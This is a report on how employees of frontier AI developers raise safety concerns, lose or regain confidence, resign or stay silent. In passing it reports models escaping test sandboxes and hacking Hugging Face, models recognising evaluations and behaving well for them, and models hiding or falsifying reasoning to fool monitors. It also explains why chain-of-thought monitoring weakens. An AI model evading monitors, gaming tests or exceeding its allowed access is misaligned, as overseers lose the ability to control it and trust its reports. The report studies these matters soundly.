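# How employees of AI developers raise safety concerns, and what changes their views

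## What it means to raise a safety concern inside an AI company

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known. Their employees and contractors see the work long before anyone else, and some come to believe, in good faith, that a model, decision or practice could cause serious harm. Such a belief is a safety concern, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. People with such a concern can raise it with a colleague, a manager or the board, take it to a regulator or a journalist, resign over it, or keep quiet. Their choice also matters to people outside the company, who have few other ways of learning what happens there. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found the industry opaque in key areas and listed whistleblower protection among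 the main remedies, along with independent testing.

Suppose an engineer is helping test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The team had planned to spend several weeks on the test, but a manager now tells them that the launch has been moved forward and they will have days. Nobody has asked the engineer to falsify anything, and the engineer does not know whether any rule sets a minimum length for the test.

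The engineer is invented, but the timetable resembles one reported at OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times wrote that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4 (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

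### Three kinds of concern

Cutting a safety test from several weeks to a few days might break the law, if a statute requires the full test or if the company has misled its customers or a regulator about how it tests. It might instead breach the company's safety framework, if that framework promises more testing than a few days allow. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them (OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework). Or the schedule might satisfy every rule and have every required approval, and an engineer might still think that a few days of testing can't find what several weeks would, and that releasing a model on such evidence is reckless. This report uses the term "judgement concern" for the belief that a permitted course of action is too dangerous.

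Misconduct and AI safety concerns can overlap. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), intentional violations of the company's AI safety policies count as misconduct, but "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" is the first example of an AI safety concern, which the company handles through a different procedure. Doing less testing than the framework requires could therefore fall under either procedure, depending on whether the person who reduced the testing knew about the requirement.

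A prosecutor can also base a legal claim on a broken promise. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies while assuring the public of strict controls. A company spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). An engineer who thought the test environment too weak in June would have had a judgement concern, but by November the same observation, combined with the company's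 public assurances, could support a legal claim.

Judgement concerns are probably the most common kind in AI, though this is inferred from the concerns that reached the public, since nobody seems to have published a count. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described what staff had privately told Gladstone AI, a firm writing a report for the US State Department. One thought their lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down, and another thought their lab's containment measures were too weak to hold the system it expected to build. More than two years later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described a debate over whether the companies can ever safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders believe researchers can fix the problem,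 while others want the companies to stop training new models. A person can hold any of these views without believing that anybody broke a rule.

When Perrigo wrote, few legal limits applied to the training of advanced models in the United States. California, Illinois and New York have since passed AI laws, but a company still decides for itself most questions of how much risk to take. It also writes its own safety framework and can leave itself room for discretion. The science is immature too. Bommasani and colleagues noted that AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science and that experts disagree about how probable the severe harms are. Until researchers know how long a good test takes, no one can write the right length into a rule.

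Reporting systems work badly for this kind of concern because they are usually used to check whether conduct broke a rule. When the concern is misconduct, an investigator at OpenAI gathers documents, interviews the people involved and determines whether a violation occurred. When it is about AI safety, OpenAI instead tries to find out whether "the right decision makers" are deciding, or have decided, with sufficient information. It says this is not a formal investigation. In the engineer's case, the people who shortened the test had the authority to do so and knew what they were giving up, so the review could end without revealing whether their decision was wrong.

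The arrangement can reasonably be defended, since no company can reopen every launch decision whenever an employee disagrees, compliance staff are poor judges of a bioweapons test, and the reviewers may still pass a concern upward. OpenAI also tells staff plainly that good-faith disagreement will leave some of them unsatisfied. But an employee with a concern about a judgement call has to persuade the people who decide, whereas one with evidence of fraud can at least demand a finding.

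Legal protection has had a similar gap. In June 2024, current and former employees of frontier companies argued in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks they were worried about were not yet regulated. The letter appears in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn*.

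### Exit, voice, loyalty and silence

The standard account of what people do when an organisation seems to be going wrong comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman began with firms and other organisations whose quality declines. Their customers or members can leave (exit) or stay and try to change things (voice). Loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave, which gives voice time to work.

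A fourth response is silence, in which a member stays but withholds a concern. It is hard to study because it looks exactly like contentment from the outside. If the engineer says nothing about the test, colleagues cannot tell whether the engineer is comfortable with it or afraid.

Hirschman's most useful point here is that the possibility of exit can strengthen voice. A manager has a reason to listen to an objector who they know could leave and would be hard to replace, even if nobody mentions leaving. Suppose the full test would delay the launch by two weeks, and only five people in the company can run it. If the manager believes that two of the five will leave if the test is refused, the delay may seem like the smaller loss. The manager has less reason to accept the delay if they think the objectors are bluffing, or if they have replacements waiting.

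Raising concerns internally works well when employees can leave but would give something up by doing so. If leaving is too easy, fewer people stay to argue. Someone with three job offers has little reason to spend months on a dispute, and the first to go are often those who cared most about quality and would have argued best.

Rob Wiblin applies the same logic to AI in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. He argues that pressure on the companies has achieved a good deal for the effort spent, partly because many people inside them want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies fear that staff will decide they are "the bad guys", making it harder to keep and hire talent. Wiblin is campaigning for more such pressure, and he offers no measurements to support his argument about incentives. The argument does fit what Hirschman would lead one to expect in an industry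 where a few people have skills that several rivals want.

Hirschman also saw that leaving is more complicated when an organisation's output affects everyone, as AI does. Unlike a diner who gives up on a bad restaurant, a researcher who leaves a frontier developer still lives in the world its models enter, and may reasonably fear that the company will behave worse without them. Perrigo reported that many of the insiders who spoke to Gladstone were weighing the likelihood that they would lose their influence over later decisions if they went public. This reasoning is sometimes sound, but Hirschman noticed that it never gives anyone a reason to leave, because the case for staying to prevent the worst gets stronger as things get worse.

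### Who decides, and where a concern can enter

Titles differ between companies, but four groups usually matter. Research teams choose training methods and build the models. Safety teams test the models and design safeguards. Executives set budgets and launch dates and settle disputes between the research and safety teams. A committee of the board oversees the executives. At OpenAI, this is the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, whose recommendations the executives can accept or reject.

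The nearest person the engineer can complain to is the head of the testing team, who may well agree but be unable to help, because an executive moved the launch date and the team only adjusted its work to fit. If the complaint were about the design of the test, the team could fix the problem itself. So the engineer has to work out who made the disputed decision as well as who will listen.

Employees can first raise a safety concern during ordinary work, such as in a research meeting, a launch review or a conversation with a manager. OpenAI tells staff that this is often the best place to do it, because judging a safety concern takes a lot of context. If that fails, an employee can go to the Compliance team, which consults experts and decides whether to pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee. OpenAI doesn't describe a way for employees to take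 a safety concern directly to the board committee.

The board's independence matters as well as its reach. When the Right to Warn letter appeared, OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous hotline and new committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on that committee until September 2024, so an employee who brought it a concern about his decisions would have been appealing partly to him. Going directly to the board has not always gone well either. By his own account, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner received an official warning from the personnel department for sharing a security memo with the board.

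A newer option is to talk to outsiders who work inside the company. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) whose staff will examine its models and safeguards as "embedded assessors". Engineers' access to them is more limited than this suggests. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to further employees. According to terms quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose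 that OpenAI declined to attest.

Employees will read those terms knowing that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, the month before. One of the researchers said he was told it was because of how he had communicated with METR. The company said the dismissals concerned the handling of sensitive information and had nothing to do with speaking out. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both accounts.

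### What outsiders can see

Nearly all public evidence about these concerns comes from people who left, leaked, signed a letter or lost a job. Resignations make the news. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) cover two of the several employees who quit publicly over safety. An engineer who asks for two more weeks of testing, gets them and goes back to work doesn't make the news, and neither does someone who joined a company worried, saw its safeguards up close and became less worried.

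A hypothetical example shows how far public reports can mislead. Suppose employees raise 1,000 concerns and the company settles 900 of them to the employees' satisfaction. If the public hears about 50 of the 100 failures and 9 of the 900 successes, newspaper readers will conclude that the company mishandles about 85 per cent of concerns, when the true figure is 10 per cent. But readers would see the same 59 cases if the company had mishandled 500 concerns and kept 450 of those failures quiet, while 9 of the 500 successes became public. They therefore cannot tell from the public record whether the company fails one time in ten or one time in two. Both rates also leave out concerns that employees never raised.

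The public cases are therefore not enough to conclude that AI companies ignore most concerns or usually punish the people who raise them. A low number of complaints or departures, which a company might cite as proof of healthy debate, is also weak evidence, because the number could be just as low if employees kept their concerns to themselves.

Claims about what "most employees" think are unreliable for a related reason. The two dozen sources in Mills's report show that serious doubts exist inside or close to two companies, but not how common they are, and some of the sources work elsewhere. Even people who speak openly may reveal little. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their case in the 2024 letter, but Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted how few details they gave. The employees cited confidentiality agreements. A leaked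 document or a named witness can still establish that a particular event happened, but measuring how often such events happen requires surveys and complete internal records.

The concerns people shared with Gladstone don't establish that people fear AI more the closer they get to it. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, made a similar claim when he told Perrigo that those who track the risks most closely are often the most concerned. He may be right, but people who take jobs tracking risk were probably more worried than their colleagues to begin with, and those who had stopped worrying had little reason to confide in Gladstone for a report on the dangers of AI.

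## What convinces employees that something is wrong, or that it is not

Public statements by insiders record how particular people say they came to a worry, but they cannot show how common that worry is. An employee who decides that something is wrong may have changed their mind about how dangerous the technology is, how well the company is handling the danger, or whether their own work there does any good. People can change their mind about one of these without the others. Some insiders have stayed at a developer while believing that AI could kill everyone, and others have left without becoming more afraid of it.

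### Broken plans and lost trust

When Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, he believed in a plan for handling the long-term dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI, which OpenAI defines as AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work). Developers would test for those dangers and promise in advance how to respond if a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and lawmakers would use those promises as a template. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Kokotajlo called this, in some sense, a betrayal of the 2022 plan.

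Kokotajlo had resigned in April, though, so the bill cannot explain his departure. He said he was uneasy about the company's culture even before November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman and then quickly took him back. Three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats, and that "sealed the deal" for him. He admitted that he had no access to what was happening behind the scenes; he believed Altman was consolidating power because it felt that way to him. He doesn't regret joining OpenAI, but he wishes he had left before the board crisis, when he was already thinking about leaving. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate about risk crucial.

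Jan Leike had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI much smarter than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and that they had finally "reached a breaking point". *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) also quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike joined Anthropic the same month, according to AI Productivity's *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic, Third Senior OpenAI Figure to Make the Switch*. Since Anthropic builds the same kind of model, he had evidently lost faith in OpenAI's leaders but not in building frontier AI.

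Both men describe a slow loss of confidence, and neither points to one piece of evidence that a colleague would have had to accept. Losing confidence changes how a person interprets later events. If a manager cuts a bioweapons test from weeks to days, an engineer who trusts the executives will assume they have a good reason and haven't had time to explain it, while one who has stopped trusting them will see the order as further proof that they can't be trusted. This trust is hard to win back because the employee no longer gives the leaders credit for the decisions that might restore it.

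Two resignations in the same week of February 2026 were also about whether a company would live up to its principles. Mrinank Sharma had worked at Anthropic since 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team. According to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, he thought he had achieved a good deal there, including studying why chatbots flatter their users, building defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and writing one of the first AI safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). But in his resignation letter, quoted by The American Bazaar, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He named no decision that had gone wrong, and AI was only one of several connected crises that worried him. The letter shows that Sharma felt there was a gap between Anthropic's values and its conduct,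 but it doesn't give outsiders enough information to judge whether there was.

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, was much more specific when she announced her resignation in a New York Times essay about the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and to keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers. Hitzig expected it to break that promise, though she did not claim it had done so already. She wrote that the company was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules" (quoted in Tech Brew's *One exit after another*), and she thought the same thing had happened at Facebook. To answer a forecast like this, a company would have to make its promise harder to break, for instance by letting an outside auditor check the answers, because having kept the promise so far doesn't show that it will keep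 it later.

### Faster progress and the race

Steven Adler spent four years at OpenAI, where he led safety work on new products, and left at the end of 2024. In his farewell post, he said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development and thought no company had solved alignment, the problem of keeping an AI system to human goals and values. His main point was that even a developer that wants to be careful has to keep up with rivals who cut corners, so everyone speeds up. He made no specific accusation against OpenAI. On the day of the post, Altman responded to a strong, cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek by saying that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Adler didn't say what he had believed when he joined, so it is unclear whether he came to see more danger or became less willing to accept it.

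Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* traces his views to school, where he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and took in the idea that AI might escape human control. He still joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of text, images and code. He assumed that governments would coordinate to slow AI development if necessary, and those years felt to him like "the warm-up to actual crunchtime".

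The models then improved much faster than he had expected. Late in 2023 he gave OpenAI's first reasoning model a tricky crossword and marvelled as it worked through the clues. The next year a Google DeepMind model reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where Coxon had won silver in 2016. Meanwhile, the coordination he had counted on did not come. In his resignation thread, which Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* translated into Croatian, he wrote that the world did not seem on course to prevent a global race. He had long feared AI, but now he had lost his reason for thinking that someone would step in.

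Coxon tried two smaller changes before he quit. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, and a week before resigning he switched from pretraining to safety research. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that the switch did not relieve his "feeling of impending doom".

He said publicly that neither company was acting responsibly. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he was more precise. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he thought the pressure to race would force it to cut corners. He finally left because of that pressure and because models were becoming harder to monitor. He seems to think that joining the race is itself irresponsible, since he called it an arrogant gamble that no private company should launch. That would make his two statements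 compatible, but it is a different accusation from saying that Anthropic had broken its safety rules.

### When the models themselves are the evidence

Events in July 2026 came close to testing whether direct evidence changes people's minds. OpenAI agents with no permitted internet access broke into Hugging Face, using a discussion forum they had hacked to coordinate the attack, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. OpenAI announced the attack and Anthropic announced that its own models had got into real computer systems during testing about a week apart. A version of Anthropic's Mythos model had already escaped a controlled sandbox in April, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, but the July attack hit another company.

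Both companies responded to the incident by pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI also paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. But the incident slowed some of OpenAI's work for only a matter of weeks. On 28 August the company began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

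The effect of the attack on Hugging Face on individuals is less clear. Coxon mentioned the summer's break-ins as a sign of danger, but this attack also gave him some hope because he thought it had made American developers more willing to agree on a slower pace. The commentator Andrew Curran had the impression that people he knew at the companies began to change their attitudes in June, a month before the attack, because of what they were seeing in internal tests. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that this is personal experience, not established fact. If Curran is right, the attack mostly confirmed what some staff already feared. It gave them a widely known example, but there is no good evidence that it changed the minds of people who weren't already worried.

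Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is the most senior person at the company to have centred a public warning on this kind of evidence. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he describes a sobering moment in mid-2023, when early results on reasoning models convinced him that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. By the time he published the essay, two days before Coxon resigned, internal results had led him to expect that fast progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly build their own successors. OpenAI's main way of checking on its models was also getting weaker.

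The method, chain-of-thought monitoring, relies on a reasoning model writing out its thinking before it answers. OpenAI trains the model on its results and tries not to reward or punish the written thinking, so the model gains nothing directly from hiding a bad intention there, and monitors can look for one. Pachocki gives three reasons why this now works less well. Models mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which the company has to supervise. They are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. He thinks these problems may be solvable, but concluded that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He asked for voluntary slowdowns, followed by mandatory safety standards.

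Monitoring matters so much in these accounts because researchers who lose it have no way to be reassured. Suppose a researcher thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a safe model passes the safety test 95 per cent of the time. If an unsafe model cannot tell the test from real use and passes only 20 per cent of the time, a pass should raise the researcher's confidence that the model is safe from 50 to about 83 per cent. If an unsafe model recognises the test and behaves well for it, passing 90 per cent of the time, a pass raises that confidence only to about 51 per cent. Coxon told Axios that models now recognise tests, and that this had become a daily part of working with them.

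### Colleagues who leave and friends who argue

Kokotajlo estimated in 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 within months. He didn't think those who left had coordinated; he described them as "people sort of individually giving up". Coxon noticed when Kokotajlo and others left, but stayed in the industry for about two more years.

Joe Benton, who had been on the same Olympiad team as Coxon, left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 for the outside evaluator METR. Coxon resigned within weeks. He says he made the decision on his own, and both men had watched the same events that summer. Colleagues do learn something when someone with inside knowledge gives up a good job, but people who share the same doubts also tend to leave at about the same time, whether or not they influence one another.

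Argument alone seems to have done little in Coxon's case. A friend failed to talk him out of pretraining by arguing that it could be dangerous for the world. Fortune (2026) reports that more senior people had made much the same argument he later made himself at least four times since 2023, and it attributes the response to his post to the post's reach and the political moment.

One challenge from outside did change what Coxon did. At Stanford on 9 November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked him why he was keeping his OpenAI shares. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" and said he liked money. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that people mocked him online and that within days he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations. It is unclear whether Reich's argument or the mockery moved him, and Coxon himself may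 not know.

### Why people join and why they stay

Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with the resignation in his reply to it. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He also said the company was trying its best, and he stayed. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, also stayed. Writing in a personal capacity, he said researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and he cited the summer's hacks. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 per cent without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

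The Next Web points out that these are personal estimates, not measurements. Many serious researchers give far lower ones. But these estimates make it hard to believe that people leave only because they think the risk is high. Coxon and Hubinger broadly agreed about the danger but disagreed about what to do next.

Marks said that companies keep building partly because of commercial pressure and partly for fear of less responsible competitors. Coxon said people at Anthropic believe that no rival will act as responsibly as they will, so they had better get there first. This argument can be right. Suppose a careless company would run a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe if it led the field, and a careful one would run a 10 per cent risk. If the careful company enters the race with an even chance of leading, the overall risk falls from 20 to 15 per cent.

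But a new competitor also makes everyone hurry. If the hurry raises the two risks to 30 and 18 per cent, the overall risk becomes 24 per cent, and the careful company should have stayed out. Nobody knows the real figures. The argument depends on how much safer the company really is and how much it speeds up the others, and its own employees are badly placed to judge either. Coxon thought Anthropic staff were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped to justify continuing.

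Influence is another reason to stay. Pachocki writes that OpenAI sought far more computing power than it had planned because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier and affect how AGI turns out. He adds that frontier research has produced useful safety methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring. He says the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that the world will need strong, aligned AI to defend itself against other AI. He also says this does not excuse recklessness.

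Influence also depends on the job. A safety researcher who stays may catch a problem that nobody else would, while a pretraining researcher who stays mostly makes the next model more capable, whatever their views on safety. Coxon had only just moved between these two kinds of work when he resigned. Two months later, he was no longer sure he should have left. He said at Stanford that he might have more impact by staying and doing safety research, and that he might go back (NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*). At the same event, he told technically minded students that they had about a year to contribute at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic before AI took over its own development (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). Ten days later, he told a reporter that he planned to work for a non-profit and that only political action would slow the companies down.

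Some people stay or join because they see less danger, or because they care more about something else. Yann LeCun, then chief scientist at Meta, was among the researchers who in 2024 thought the threat to humanity was overhyped and AGI was still decades away. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May 2026, at about the time Coxon arrived at the company. He said the next few years at the frontier would be "especially formative" and that he was eager to get back to research (Fortune). In his announcement, he did not cite the company's reputation on safety, which was why Coxon had joined.

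Good results can also reassure worried employees, and they should. Pachocki reports that Astra is significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Executives at both companies say that more powerful models generally follow their users' intentions better, although the consequences can be worse when they don't. An employee who feared that alignment would fall steadily further behind capability has some reason to reconsider, though less if the models can tell when they are being tested.

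There are few first-hand accounts of employees becoming less worried, but a further test could have that effect. The engineer who objected to the shortened bioweapons test, for example, might ask the team to run the short version on several older models that it has already examined in full. If the short test finds everything the long one did on each model, the engineer should probably drop the objection.

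### How many employees think so

The debate inside the companies had become more public by 24 November 2026, when Mills reported on it for Axios. More than two dozen sources said that unreleased models had become difficult, and at times impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy human monitors. According to the sources, many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest models. Several feared that executives would put profits first or had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

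Employees who think the problem is fixable and those who want all new training to stop could both accept all of these observations. They disagree about whether researchers can build methods of control that still work on a system smarter than the researchers themselves. One researcher told Mills that much smarter models would succeed in tricking people, at which point many existing methods would fail. Pachocki seems closer to those who think the problem is fixable, because he considers the monitoring problems "not necessarily insurmountable." Employees who want to keep the models inside the company also assume that a model is less dangerous there.

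Anthropic rejected that assumption in its reply. A spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, that the company might slow down even when that was to its disadvantage, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Altman had also praised a proposal by Pachocki for industry-wide limits on development. Coxon had already told his Stanford audience that the companies pay lip service to slowing down so that their employees don't leave en masse. He may be right about the motive, but delaying pretraining sets a company back whatever its reason for doing so.

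The report gives no headcount for "many" employees, and nobody outside the companies knows the number. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a July 2026 letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, but signing a letter is not the same as answering a survey. The thirteen signatures on the 2024 letter can't serve as a baseline, because the two letters called for different things.

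Surveys of researchers are of limited help in judging whether opinion among AI developers' staff has changed. AI Impacts, a research group, polled machine learning researchers in 2022, and the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, or 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate four years later is close to that, but it is only one person's estimate.

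Even a survey repeated every year could mislead if it reported only the average. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 employees are worried, 20 of those 40 leave, and the company replaces them with people who are not worried. The next survey will show only 20 worried employees, although nobody has changed their mind. Kokotajlo's figures for OpenAI suggest that departures on this scale can happen, at least within a safety group. To find out what changes people's views, researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions over several years, including those who leave.

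Selection may also explain the pattern Marks described, in which more senior employees are more concerned. Anthropic has presented itself as the safety-minded developer since its founders left OpenAI to start it, so its earliest employees may well have been the most worried when they joined.

### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

People are often wrong about what changed their minds. They tend to remember the last event before a decision, because it makes a better story, and forget the months they spent gradually moving towards that decision. Kokotajlo was thinking of leaving before the board crisis that "sealed the deal", and Leike had been disagreeing with his bosses for some time before he left. Without the crisis, Kokotajlo might have left over something else and now give that as the reason.

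A resignation statement is also meant to persuade. Someone who hopes to move the public will choose the reasons most likely to do so, and may leave out boredom, exhaustion or a quarrel with a manager. Coxon made up his mind before he sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, some of whom quickly spread his message. There is little evidence for critics' claim that the resignation and its publicity were a coordinated plot to bring in regulation favouring the biggest companies. Coxon also left two months before his Anthropic shares vested, which is evidence against a simple financial motive.

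Employees who stay have their own reasons to be selective. Kokotajlo warned that majority opinion and incentives shape what counts as a reasonable view inside a company, so it is unsurprising when a developer concludes that humanity will be better off if it wins the race. That is a reason to check the conclusion carefully, but it doesn't make it false. Public statements by current employees can understate or overstate the danger. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than they do to the press (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)), while sceptics think the companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem all-powerful.

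Outsiders also guess at why employees leave. Tech Brew presented the departures of February 2026 as a pattern of safety staff leaving over ethical concerns, but two of its four "loud" exits were xAI co-founders who had posted friendly farewells, and Elon Musk implied he had pushed them out. Even Kokotajlo could only suspect that the colleagues who left OpenAI after him shared his reasons. Something a person wrote before the decision, such as a note to a manager or a message to a friend, is usually better evidence than an interview given after it. The best such record is a prediction of what would make them leave or reassure them.

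## Why employees with concerns stay silent

A worried employee who decides to stay may still tell nobody. An engineer whose team lost most of its time for a bioweapons test might fear for their job or expect the launch to go ahead regardless. They might also suspect they have misread the situation, feel that complaining would let the team down, or assume that everyone else is content. These reasons look the same to a manager, but a remedy for one does little for the others. For example, an anonymous hotline protects an engineer who fears for their job but doesn't help one who thinks nobody will act on the report.

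To find the cause, it helps to imagine changing one thing about the situation and ask whether the employee would then speak.

| The employee would speak if... | Likely cause | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| nobody could trace the concern to them | Fear of harm to themselves | Protection from retaliation, or a trusted person who raises it for them |
| they knew the decision could still change | Belief that speaking is useless | Access to whoever made the decision, and a reasoned answer |
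| an expert they respect had checked their reasoning | Doubt about their own judgement | A second opinion, or a small test |
| it would not make the team or company look bad | Loyalty | A way to raise it in private, as help with a shared goal |
| they learned that several colleagues agreed | Mistaken belief that nobody else is worried | An anonymous poll of the team |

The risk of speaking and the low chance of success can also combine to keep an employee silent. Suppose the engineer values a proper test twice as much as avoiding a career setback, but sees only a 5 per cent chance of getting the test and a 20 per cent chance of the setback. If the setback counts as a loss of 1, speaking has an expected benefit of 0.1 and an expected loss of 0.2. Halving the risk of a setback or doubling the chance of a test would only make the two equal. If the company does both, the expected benefit is twice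 the expected loss, and the engineer has a good reason to speak.

### What people hold back, and why

Employees who stay silent often fear damaging relationships rather than being dismissed. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees about what they kept from their bosses. According to a summary by Psych Safety, 34 recalled having an important concern that they felt they could not raise with those above them, and about half were usually comfortable speaking up. The reason they gave most often was fear of being labelled negatively and harming valued relationships. An account republished by NYU Stern lists futility third and quotes one employee as saying that a comment "was unlikely to change anything".

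The interviewees were part-time MBA students at one university who worked in fields such as consulting, finance and advertising, so they may not resemble AI researchers. The figure of 34 out of 40 counts anyone who had ever held back, so it doesn't measure what share of their concerns people withhold. The subjects they kept quiet about are more telling, and the most common was the competence or performance of a colleague or supervisor. An engineer who says that a launch is reckless is also questioning the competence of the person who approved it, even if the engineer would rather talk only about the model.

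Many employees keep quiet even though they have never seen anyone punished for speaking up. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), James Detert and Amy Edmondson traced this silence to unspoken rules about hierarchy that employees take for granted. They ran four studies, beginning with nearly 200 interviews at a multinational technology company. Employees believed that a boss would take criticism of a project personally, that they needed solid data or a solution before speaking, and that they should not go over the boss's head or embarrass the boss in public. They also believed that speaking up damages careers. In the later surveys, people who held these beliefs more strongly reported more silence, even after the researchers controlled for personality and working conditions.

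These are self-reports of beliefs and behaviour, so they cannot prove that the beliefs cause the silence. But they suggest why a team can stay quiet even if its manager has never punished anyone. New employees already believe the rules when they join, and the manager may have to contradict those rules openly. The rule about solid data does particular harm in AI safety, because an engineer who thinks a test was too short lacks the data that a longer test would have produced.

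Doubt about one's own judgement is sometimes justified, though. The engineer knows the test well but may know little about the filters, monitoring and access limits that other teams have built around the model. A colleague who has worked on those could settle the doubt in an afternoon. The doubt becomes a problem when the engineer treats it as a reason not to ask.

*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) combined a meta-analysis of earlier studies with a survey that followed employees over several months. It found that speaking up and staying silent are not simple opposites, since someone can offer plenty of ideas while withholding their biggest worry. Employees who thought they had influence spoke up more, but how much they withheld depended more on psychological safety, the shared belief in a team that one can speak up without being punished or humiliated.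 Active discussion in meetings is therefore poor evidence that a team has no hidden concerns.

Influence still seems to affect whether employees stay silent. NYU Stern reports that Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan linked withholding concerns to feeling one has little power at work, in a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. The findings are compatible if people who feel powerless think they can't change a decision and also feel less protected when they try. For a junior researcher at a frontier developer, fear and futility may be hard to separate.

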